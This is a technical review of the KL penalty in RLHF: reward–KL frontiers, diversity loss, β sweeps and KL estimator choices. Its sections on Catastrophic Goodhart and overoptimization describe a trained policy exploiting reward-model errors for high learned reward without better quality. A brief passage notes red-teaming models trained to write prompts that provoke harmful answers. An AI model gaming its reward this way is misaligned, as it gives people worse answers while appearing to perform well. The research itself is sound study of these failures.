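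Here s is the text so far, a is the next token and V(s) estimates the value of s. Training adjusts the model and V together until Q matches the returns from sampled answers. The formula resembles the one behind DPO, but applies to single tokens instead of whole answers.

Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and reply in dialogues. They ran each algorithm at a range of β values and plotted the final learned reward against the final KL on held-out prompts. The curves for the two algorithms nearly coincided on both tasks. The differences looked like noise, and reward did not rise steadily with KL. They also proved that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, which makes the similarity less surprising. The runs were small, taking about five hours each on four GPUs.

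The comparison supports the view that β mostly selects a point on a reward–KL frontier and that the choice between KLQ and PPO barely changes the frontier. It has no gold score, so it cannot show where overoptimization begins. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's answers were preferred to PPO's at every β on both tasks. Brown and colleagues used only 32 prompts per task, with the answers judged in both orders, and report wide intervals even at 80% confidence. If the preference is real, two models can match on learned reward and KL and still differ in quality.

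That would not contradict the finding that gold reward depends only on KL, because Gao and colleagues showed this only within PPO. They caution against using KL to compare different methods. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of only about 10 nats even with n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL for a similar amount of optimization. A model can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL without making the answers better or worse.

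### High learned reward at a small KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL from the reference model can fail to keep a model where the reward model is roughly accurate. Developers often assume that it does, and so treat a small KL as a safeguard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

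The learned reward of an answer is its true quality plus the reward model's error. The effect of limiting KL depends on how quickly the probability of very large rewards shrinks. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the learned reward of the reference model's answers has a heavy tail, then for any reward level and any positive KL, however small, some model exceeds that reward while staying within that KL. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality has a light tail, the true quality of such a model approaches a value no better than the reference model's as the KL goes to zero.

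To see why, suppose the reference model's answers earn a learned reward above t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. A new model raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average learned reward is at least 10 points higher, because about 10/t more of its answers are worth more than t each. The table compares the KL of this change with the KL of the same change under a light tail, where the reference model's probability of exceeding t is e^(−t).

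| Reward t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The KL is roughly the new probability of the extreme answers times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has increased. With the heavy tail, the logarithm grows slowly as t increases, while the new probability falls in proportion to 1/t, so the KL shrinks toward zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the KL stays near 10 nats. Gaining 10 points with this light tail requires a KL of at least 7.6 nats.

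In the last row, the model with the heavy tail gives an absurdly overrated answer once in a thousand attempts and an ordinary answer the rest of the time, so the user would see almost no change in quality. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.001 points from a gain of at least 10. Raising β a hundredfold would increase the penalty to only 0.1 points.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training would find them. In the example, the reference model would produce the extreme answer once in a trillion attempts, so training would almost never sample it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together under a fixed β, and that true quality might then grow too.

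They worry more about training that holds the KL at a fixed value, as in some of the runs by Ziegler and colleagues. If a model uses more of a fixed amount of KL to exploit larger errors, it has less left for its ordinary answers. Those answers could fall back toward the reference model's quality with little loss of reward, so they expect true quality to end up near where it started. This argument is informal, and they did not test it in a training run.

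Limiting the range of the reward removes the problem, because no single answer can then outweigh thousands of others. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average cannot rise by more than the square root of half the KL, which is 0.1 points at a KL of 0.02 nats. A bounded reward can still be mistaken. Verifiable rewards that mark answers as right or wrong are bounded in this way, which is relevant to the recipes that set β to zero.

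### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores have heavy tails, using two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The OpenAssistant model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model, and these scores also looked light-tailed.

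Random samples rarely include extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The light-tailed example above gained 10 points with less KL. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail. Both reward models are also small by current standards.

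Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal model grows without bound as β approaches zero. Because the learned reward U is the sum of true quality V and error X, the factor exp(U/β) in the target distribution splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The target therefore favors high-quality answers as strongly as if the reward had no error. Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5 the target gains 4 points of learned reward, of which 2 are true quality. At β = 0.25 it gains 8, of which 4 are true quality. In this case, weakening the penalty always increases true quality, as is commonly believed.

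Gao and colleagues derive the same even split for errors of this kind, and they point out that such errors alone could never make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. The gold score did fall, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

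Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in middling answers. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops selecting for quality. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models do not. Measuring the reward's tail is not enough to tell whether a weaker penalty helps, because that also depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong.

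## Experiments that vary the penalty and measure generalization and diversity

Kirk and colleagues measured how well a model handles unfamiliar prompts and how much its answers to the same prompt vary. A reward score, even one from a gold model, does not measure either of these. They first compared RLHF at a single β with supervised fine-tuning, then varied β to see whether a stronger penalty would restore the diversity that RLHF had removed.

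### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons from the data set of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained with PPO at β = 0.05, as Stiennon and colleagues had, and used news articles to test generalization to unfamiliar text.

The second task was following instructions. They tested finished models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that had fine-tuned the same LLaMA model, on three sets of prompts. The first set came from the same procedure as the training prompts. The second, AlpacaEval, collects prompts from other public data sets. They wrote the third and hardest set, Sequential Instructions, with the help of a language model. Each of its prompts asks for several linked steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome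 and discussing its significance today.

RLHF had a higher win rate than supervised fine-tuning on every test set, whether or not the set resembled the training data. But its generalization gap, the drop in performance on unfamiliar data, was clearly smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning only on Sequential Instructions. The gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, and all the summarizers did worse on news than on Reddit posts by similar amounts.

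The best-of-16 control helps explain the summarization result. It beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news, and had the same generalization gap as the supervised model. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, a small drop given that people also agree less with each other about news summaries. Because the reward model generalized well, Kirk and colleagues attribute best-of-16's losses on news to the supervised model that wrote the candidates. On instructions, however, RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three sets.

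These win rates come from GPT-4's judgments. Its choices matched human choices 71.7% of the time on Reddit summaries and 65.5% on news, about as often as people match each other. But on 25 news articles, human raters preferred the RLHF and supervised models' summaries to the reference summary each 30% of the time. On the same articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF summary over the reference 24% of the time and the supervised summary 8% of the time. A sample of 25 is too small to overturn the main result, but it leaves some doubt about how much RLHF helped on news.

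### Less variety for each prompt

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity on summaries sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning on both distinct n-grams and sentence-embedding distance, but there was no meaningful difference on the entailment-based score. Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less.

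Kirk and colleagues repeated the comparison with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The table gives their published scores for the largest model they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over three ways of dividing the Reddit data.

| Measure | Per-input, supervised | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, supervised | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
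| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entailment-based score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, this model wrote nearly identical summaries of any given post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, also lost across-input diversity, with its embedding distance falling from 0.73 to 0.63.

Kirk and colleagues found small losses of across-input diversity in the LLaMA model, and claimed the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes outputs more alike even when the prompts differ. On the two measures that changed, best-of-16 outputs were about as diverse across inputs as the supervised model's, or more so. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss.

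They found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models, and suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find a loss of diversity on instructions. They trained four newer models on Reddit summaries and on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions, and sampled 10 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The table converts their similarity scores into embedding distances.

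| Model | Summaries, supervised | Summaries, RLHF | Instructions, supervised | Instructions, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The distance fell in all eight comparisons. The loss of per-input diversity under RLHF is therefore well supported.

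### The sweep over β

Kirk and colleagues expected that raising β might trade performance for diversity, since the penalty pulls the model toward the more diverse supervised model. They trained LLaMA summarizers at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and measured win rates on Reddit posts and news, along with both kinds of diversity. Higher penalties generally lowered performance, as expected, but they also lowered diversity. The researchers concluded that changing β does not trade one for the other.

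Kirk and colleagues published these results only as charts. The error bars on per-input diversity show how much the scores varied between posts, not how much they would vary between repeated training runs. The sweep appears to use one run at each β. Kirk and colleagues noted that changing the random seed made little difference to RLHF in their OPT experiments, but they did not report checking this for the sweep, and the seed could matter more at an extreme β.

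### Why the optimum cannot explain the drop

Under the closed-form solution, diversity can fall as β rises only if the reference model is less diverse than the model trained with a weak penalty. Here the reference model was more diverse, and a strong enough penalty should have kept the trained model close to it.

A short calculation shows how close. The reference model has a KL of zero from itself, so its value on the objective is just its average reward. Any model that does at least as well on the objective must therefore satisfy

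KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ [ average reward of π − average reward of π_ref ] / β

If training adds 2 points of reward, the KL could be as high as 200 nats at β = 0.01, which is enough for almost any change in behavior. At β = 1 it could be at most 2 nats.

A KL of 2 nats leaves little room for repetition. The trained model's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the reference model minus its KL. If the reference model's most likely summary of a post has a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is at least 13.8 nats whatever the trained model writes. Its entropy is then at least 11.8 nats, as high as if it chose evenly among 135,000 summaries.

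If the model at β = 1 had lost most of its variety, it would almost certainly have scored lower on its own objective at the end of training than at the start. That would mean the optimization had failed, since the best model under the objective can't score lower than the reference model. This argument is not conclusive, because entropy and measured diversity are different. A model could choose among 135,000 summaries that differ only in a word or two, and the n-gram and embedding scores would rate them as similar. The KL of the four models would help settle this, but the results of the sweep do not include it.

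### Loss of diversity through random drift

Training can reduce diversity even when the objective doesn't favor less diverse outputs. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a task simple enough to analyze exactly in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They generated a random network of 100 nodes joined by one-way links. A very small, single-layer language model received a start node and a target node and had to write a path between them. Most pairs had many valid paths. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on example paths, then trained the model with policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO, using a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else.

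With no penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different valid paths it produced kept falling until it wrote only one for each pair. By then, accuracy on new pairs had also started to fall.

Wang and colleagues prove that this decline continues, on average, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. The cause is chance, as it probably was when Qwen2.5-3B settled on a single number in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good next nodes with equal probability. A training batch is equally likely to push the model toward either one, so the average change in its raw scores is zero. But a change of one point in either direction moves the probabilities from 50/50 to 73/27, and the chance that two samples will be different falls from 50% to 39%. Random steps away from an even split therefore lower diversity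 in either direction, and nothing in the reward reverses them.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems that each have several correct solutions. They also wrote a program that identifies which solution an answer uses. To separate diversity from accuracy, they measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B. On Python problems, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way, but after training this number dropped to as few as 22.

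They also attribute the loss of diversity to the training process rather than the reward, because training seldom reinforces a solution that has become rare. To counter this, they stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally. This improved both accuracy and diversity. They had not changed the task reward, so higher accuracy did not require the earlier loss of diversity.

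### A sweep in which the penalty preserved diversity

Wang and colleagues also trained their path-finding model with a KL penalty. Their Theorem 4.4 describes the point where such training settles. For each next node k, the probability is either zero or

q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp( p(k) / λ )

Here q_base is the probability under the model before reinforcement learning, p(k) is the chance that a path through k is valid, and λ is the penalty coefficient, which corresponds to β. Apart from the zero case, the formula has the same form as the target distribution, with p(k) as the reward. The zero case covers nodes the model no longer tries, and the penalty cannot bring them back.

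For example, suppose the model before reinforcement learning gives two good nodes probabilities of 60% and 10%, and a bad node 30%. If paths through the good nodes always succeed and paths through the bad one always fail, training settles at these values:

| λ | First good node | Second good node | Bad node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 0.002% |

A stronger penalty lowers accuracy because the bad node keeps more of its probability. The first good node stays six times as likely as the second in both rows, as the closed-form solution requires for equally rewarded answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) concludes from the same property that a KL penalty can preserve but not increase diversity among correct answers.

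In the experiment, a higher λ gave more distinct valid paths but lower training accuracy. The drop in accuracy follows from the theorem. The gain in diversity probably comes from the penalty's effect on drift, since the odds between good nodes at the settling point barely depend on λ. When a good node by chance becomes more common than it was originally, the penalty pushes it back, more strongly when λ is larger.

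In a second sweep, Wang and colleagues tested how the penalty affects new learning. The reinforcement learning included some pairs of nodes that the model had not seen in supervised fine-tuning and left out some pairs that it had seen. Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but steadily lost accuracy on the pairs that reinforcement learning left out. Strong penalties slowed learning on the new pairs and limited the improvement on pairs that neither stage had covered. The best balance came at λ = 0.0001, the weakest nonzero penalty that they mention.

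Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable and hurts when it is weak. If the starting model rarely chooses a good node, the penalty keeps the trained model from choosing it often. This could explain why some researchers report that the penalty improves generalization and others report that it hurts. The second sweep supports the claim, since the penalty did the most harm on pairs that the starting model handled badly. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare starting models of different quality.

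### What could reverse the effect

In the planning study, the penalty had the effect the objective implies, but the model had only one layer and the reward was exact. Kirk and colleagues trained a much larger model on a learned reward, using a more complicated procedure. Several features of their training could make a stronger penalty reduce diversity. The following explanations are hypotheses that Kirk and colleagues did not test.

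The learning rate is the simplest candidate. They tried five values between 0.0000015 and 0.00003 and kept 0.000015, which gave the highest reward on validation data. They don't describe a separate search for each β. Going from β = 0.05 to β = 1 multiplies the penalty by 20, so a learning rate that suits the weaker penalty may be too high for the stronger one. Each correction toward the reference model could then overshoot. Mukobi and colleagues also tuned their settings at a single β, and their runs at values of β far from that one did worse on learned reward.

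PPO also responds to the penalty with a delay. The usual implementation computes the log-ratio between the two models once per batch of answers and reuses it for every update on that batch. Kirk and colleagues made four updates on each batch of 256 summaries, so drift during those updates went unpenalized until the next batch, when the penalty may have been suddenly large. The log-ratio of a single summary is also a noisy estimate of the KL, and that noise is weighted 20 times as heavily at β = 1 as at β = 0.05.

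Another possible cause is the normalization of advantages. An advantage is the amount by which an answer's reward, after the penalty, exceeds what the training code expected. PPO makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Kirk and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, a common way to keep training stable. At the target distribution, however, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer:

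r(y) − β · log[ π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ] = β · log Z

The true advantages are then all zero, so the estimates contain only error. Normalization scales this error up to the size of a real signal, so the model keeps taking full-sized steps in random directions. With a large β, the target is close to the starting point, so a run would reach it early and spend more of its time on random steps. The settings list 750 PPO steps, but the main run at β = 0.05 had converged by about step 250, and Kirk and colleagues stopped it early. Random steps tend to reduce diversity, as in the path-finding model, but a strong penalty also corrects them, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

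The way expected reward is estimated may add to the problem. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network initialized from the reward model. Kirk and colleagues used the language model's own network, with a randomly initialized output layer for the estimate. Early estimates would be poor, and training to improve them would also change the layers that generate the summaries. With a larger β, the estimate must also account for a larger penalty, so these side effects could grow.

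Finally, they froze the first 80% of the model's layers to save computation. Every change therefore had to be made in the remaining layers, so an update meant for one summary may affect many others. Freezing layers cannot by itself force the model to lose diversity, because training could still have left the model unchanged.

To separate these explanations from a real effect of β, one could repeat the run at β = 1 with several seeds and a lower learning rate, recording the KL throughout. If diversity returned to near the supervised model's level, the original drop would have come from the optimization.

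### Other sweeps that measure diversity

Sun and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication and found the opposite trend. They trained Gemma-2B with PPO at β = 0.05 and 0.075, and the higher value gave more diverse output and a lower reward. But the two values are close together and near the bottom of the range that Kirk and colleagues tested, so the trend could still reverse at β = 0.5 or 1.

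The same experiments suggest that diversity depends on more than β. Sun and colleagues added a bonus for unusual word choices that lead to text that a small auxiliary network fails to predict. For Gemma-2B's Reddit summaries, the bonus raised the embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.33 without lowering the reward. They also took the models trained on instructions and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of questions unlike the training data. For all four models, GPT-4 gave the version trained with the bonus a higher overall score, for example 5.68 instead of 5.35 for Gemma-2B. The tradeoff that Kirk and colleagues found between generalization and diversity is therefore not inevitable.

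*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) also varied β when training a model to write test prompts that provoke harmful answers from a second model. As expected, raising β made the test prompts more varied but less effective, and no value of β gave both variety and effectiveness.

Studies with verifiable rewards often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always tries the same approach gains little from extra attempts, so pass@k at large k partly reflects diversity. *AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three values of β and tested each resulting model on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over the five sets.

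| β | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.0005 | 43.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.001 | 42.5% | 77.0% |

The penalty slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy and did not improve pass@256. The method learns mostly by making wrong answers less likely, which may leave less diversity loss for a penalty to prevent. The penalties were also very weak. The paper favors β = 0, but notes that performance declined noticeably when training without a penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

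A stronger penalty did make a difference in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trained a model to prove theorems using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of estimating the expected reward with a network. In ordinary training, the model became worse than the original at finding a proof when given many attempts. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 stopped this decline but did not substantially improve on the original model. The paper's explanation is that training still failed to reinforce correct proofs that the model rarely wrote.

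*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards that depend on the model's own output probabilities, such as its confidence in an answer, and not on whether the answer is right. These rewards push the model directly toward low entropy. For a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on its own confidence, a KL penalty of 0.005 kept entropy higher than no penalty and slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

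None of these results shows an effect in the direction that Kirk and colleagues found, although the coefficients are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. Few sweeps reach penalties as strong as theirs, but a small one by Xiao and colleagues does. In that sweep, entropy rose with β and every model stayed very close to the reference. This is only one setup, but it makes it more likely that the opposite result came from how Kirk and colleagues trained their models than from the penalty itself.

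## Why the same coefficient acts differently from one training run to the next

Published sweeps of the penalty have used coefficients from 0.0001 to 1, but a run with a larger coefficient does not always have a stronger penalty. The coefficient, β, is the number of reward points deducted per nat of KL, so its effect depends on how large the rewards are. It also depends on how the training code estimates KL, where the code applies the estimate, and how long training lasts.

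### Reward scale and normalization

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a constant c. The objective becomes

E[ c · r ] − β · KL = c · ( E[r] − (β/c) · KL )

The factor c in front of the bracket does not affect which model is best, so doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving β. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve, the target's KL at β = 0.1 is 50 nats when their standard deviation is 1 and 200 nats when it is 2. Reward models can easily differ this much in scale, because one that fits its training comparisons more confidently gives larger score differences.

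Many algorithms also normalize rewards during training. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how they do it. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and normalizes the result, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. GRPO normalizes only the reward and adds the penalty separately. To normalize, it subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Doubling every reward then has no effect, because the division cancels it.

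Under GRPO, the strength of the penalty relative to the reward depends on how much the rewards for a prompt vary, because GRPO divides them by their standard deviation s. This has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by s. Suppose the model writes eight answers, each earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, s is 0.5, and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 on the original reward scale. If only one is correct, s is 0.33, and the same β acts like 0.033. If all eight are correct, the reward gives no signal and only the penalty acts. The effective penalty therefore changes as the model improves, even though β is fixed.

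### Answer length

The KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token summary and 10 nats over a 1,000-token solution. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 points for the summary and 0.5 points for the solution. If a good answer earns one point in either case, the same β penalizes the same drift per token ten times as heavily in the solution.

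Averaging over tokens removes this effect but makes the penalty much weaker. If the code subtracts β times the average log-ratio instead of the sum, a β of 0.1 on 1,000-token answers is equivalent to a β of 0.0001 on the sum. GRPO also divides by answer length, but the formula that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* divides both the reward term and the penalty. The balance between the two within an answer does not change, although each token of a long answer has less influence on training.

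The same ambiguity affects reported KL. A value of 0.05 nats means very little drift if it is the total for an answer, but if it is a per-token average over 1,000-token answers, the total is 50 nats.

### Three estimates of KL

Training code estimates KL from the answers the model samples. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's probability for it. Three estimates are common:

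k₁ = −log ρ

k₂ = ½ · (log ρ)²

k₃ = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k₁ is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. The table applies all three estimates to the earlier two-answer example, with A and B now single tokens. The reference model gives each 50%, the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the true reverse KL is 0.37 nats.

| Sampled token | How often the trained model samples it | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
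| A | 90% | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| B | 10% | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

k₁ and k₃ are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the true KL, while k₂ is too low here. Developers often prefer k₃ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. If the trained model's probabilities were 55% and 45%, the standard deviation of k₃ would be about 150 times smaller than that of k₁. At 90% and 10% it is slightly larger, which illustrates the warning by Liu and colleagues that k₃ is not always the better estimate.

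### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training software adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. It follows the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. PPO puts the KL estimate in the reward, where the code treats it as a fixed number, while GRPO puts it in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate's formula directly.

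The two placements give different gradients because KL depends on the model in two ways. The model's probabilities appear in the log-ratio for each token, and they also determine how often each token comes up. For an unbiased estimate k, the full gradient has a term for each:

∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π(y) ]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate, E[k], has two terms, E[∇k] and E[k ∇log π]. Putting k in the loss produces only the first, and putting it in the reward produces only the second. An estimate can therefore have the correct average and still push the model in the wrong direction.

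With k₁, the E[∇k] term is always zero. The reference model's probability is a constant, so ∇k₁ is ∇log π(y). Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising some of them lowers others, and on average the effects cancel. Putting k₁ in the loss therefore adds noise but doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model, whatever the value of β, whereas putting it in the reward gives the full gradient.

The next table shows the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A against B in the two-token example. A positive number means the penalty pulls the probability of A back toward 50%.

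| Estimate and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.20 |
| k₁ in the reward | 0.20 |
| k₂ in the loss | 0.20 |
| k₁ in the loss | 0 |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.40 |
| k₃ in the reward | −0.20 |

k₂ is a biased estimate of KL, but in the loss it gives the correct gradient, as both Liu and colleagues and Tang and Munos prove. k₃ in the reward pushes the model away from the reference. Its value is 2.39 for B and 0.14 for A, so the larger deduction falls on B, which training has already made too rare.

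k₃ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, pulls toward the reference model, but with a different strength. In the table its pull is twice the correct one. If the reference model instead gave A only 1% and the trained model gave it 50%, the pull would be 0.49, less than half of the correct 1.15. The reason is that k₃ in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL, which is more sensitive to lost behavior and less sensitive to new behavior.

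The forward KL also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The ordinary target gives the better answer 99.995%, but this one gives it 95%. Two samples would differ about 9% of the time instead of about 0.01%. In simulations with 100 possible answers, Tang and Munos found that training with k₃ in the loss did approach the forward KL's optimum and not the ordinary target. Researchers who use the same β with different code may therefore be aiming for very different amounts of diversity.

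When the code adds a separate KL penalty for each token to the loss, the gradient leaves out how an early token affects the KL of later ones. An opening phrase therefore gets no extra penalty for leading into text the reference model would rarely write. Subtracting the sum of the penalties over the whole answer from the reward accounts for this effect.

These calculations also apply only when the current model wrote the answers. Training often makes several updates on one batch, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version. Correcting for this requires weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's penalty omits this weight, so its gradient does not in general match the intended objective.

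### Experiments with different estimates and placements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k₁ and k₃ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference was the model before training, and they sampled five answers per problem during training. They measured in-distribution performance on two other sets of mathematics problems and out-of-distribution performance on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The final scores are averages over 32 attempts per question and three random seeds.

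k₃ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, which is what a penalty with the wrong sign might do. k₁ in the loss made training unstable in several runs, including Llama's at every β except 0.1. Liu and colleagues also tested k₁ in the loss, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.5, and found training curves almost identical to those without a penalty. A sweep over β with this code would mostly measure the effect of added noise.

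Training was stable with k₁ in the reward and with k₃ in the loss, and in both cases raising β lowered performance in-distribution and out-of-distribution. At the same β, k₁ in the reward did better than k₃ in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. The choice of estimate and placement can therefore change out-of-distribution performance considerably at the same β.

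Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use an implementation with an unbiased gradient by default. In a further test that supports this, k₃ performed better when added to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, than when added to the loss alone. But most of the comparisons are between runs with the same β, not runs that reached the same KL. Weaker penalties gave better scores throughout, so k₁ in the reward might have done better partly because it constrained the model less. Shah and colleagues did find that Qwen's forward KL from the reference was higher with k₁ in the reward than with k₃ in the loss, but they say this does not directly explain the difference in performance.

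Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and found that k₃ in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at each KL. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when drift is small, so it matters little which one the code penalizes. When they instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it initially resembled much less, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL between them, while k₃ in the loss made little progress.

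The evidence on entropy is mixed. Qwen's entropy was lower with k₁ in the reward than with k₃ in the loss, as expected from the two optima. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k₂ in the loss than with k₃ in the loss, even though k₂ in the loss should have the same gradient as k₁ in the reward. Their model was smaller and their β of 0.5 was much larger, so the policy may have drifted too little for the difference in optima to matter.

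The age of the training samples can affect whether a penalty helps. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, with one copy of the model writing answers while another learns from them. This is faster, but the answers come from a version several updates old. On a number puzzle, this training was unstable without a penalty, and adding either k₁ to the reward or k₃ to the loss, with β = 0.005, stabilized it. When they used fresh samples to train a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best.

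### Adjusting β to reach a chosen KL

Ziegler and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing a target KL and letting a controller adjust β. Lambert gives the update rule as

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · ( 1 + 0.1 · e )

The clip function limits the relative error e to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 9 nats, e is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. If the measured KL is 15 nats, the function cuts e from 0.5 to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. That is the largest change possible in one update, so β needs at least 35 updates to double.

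The controller adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a value the developer sets, whereas with a fixed β the KL depends on how training goes. If the rewards double, the controller can compensate by roughly doubling β. Runs with different random seeds also end up at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. However, if a paper reports only the starting β of such a run, readers can infer little about the penalty the model received.

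Lambert reports that developers who still use a penalty have mostly returned to a small fixed β. The training library Open Instruct, for example, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. With a fixed β, some runs drift further than others, depending on how much reward the drift brings. A controller holds the model near the target even when further drift would improve the model, or when the reward model has become unreliable well before the target is reached.

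### Other limits on drift

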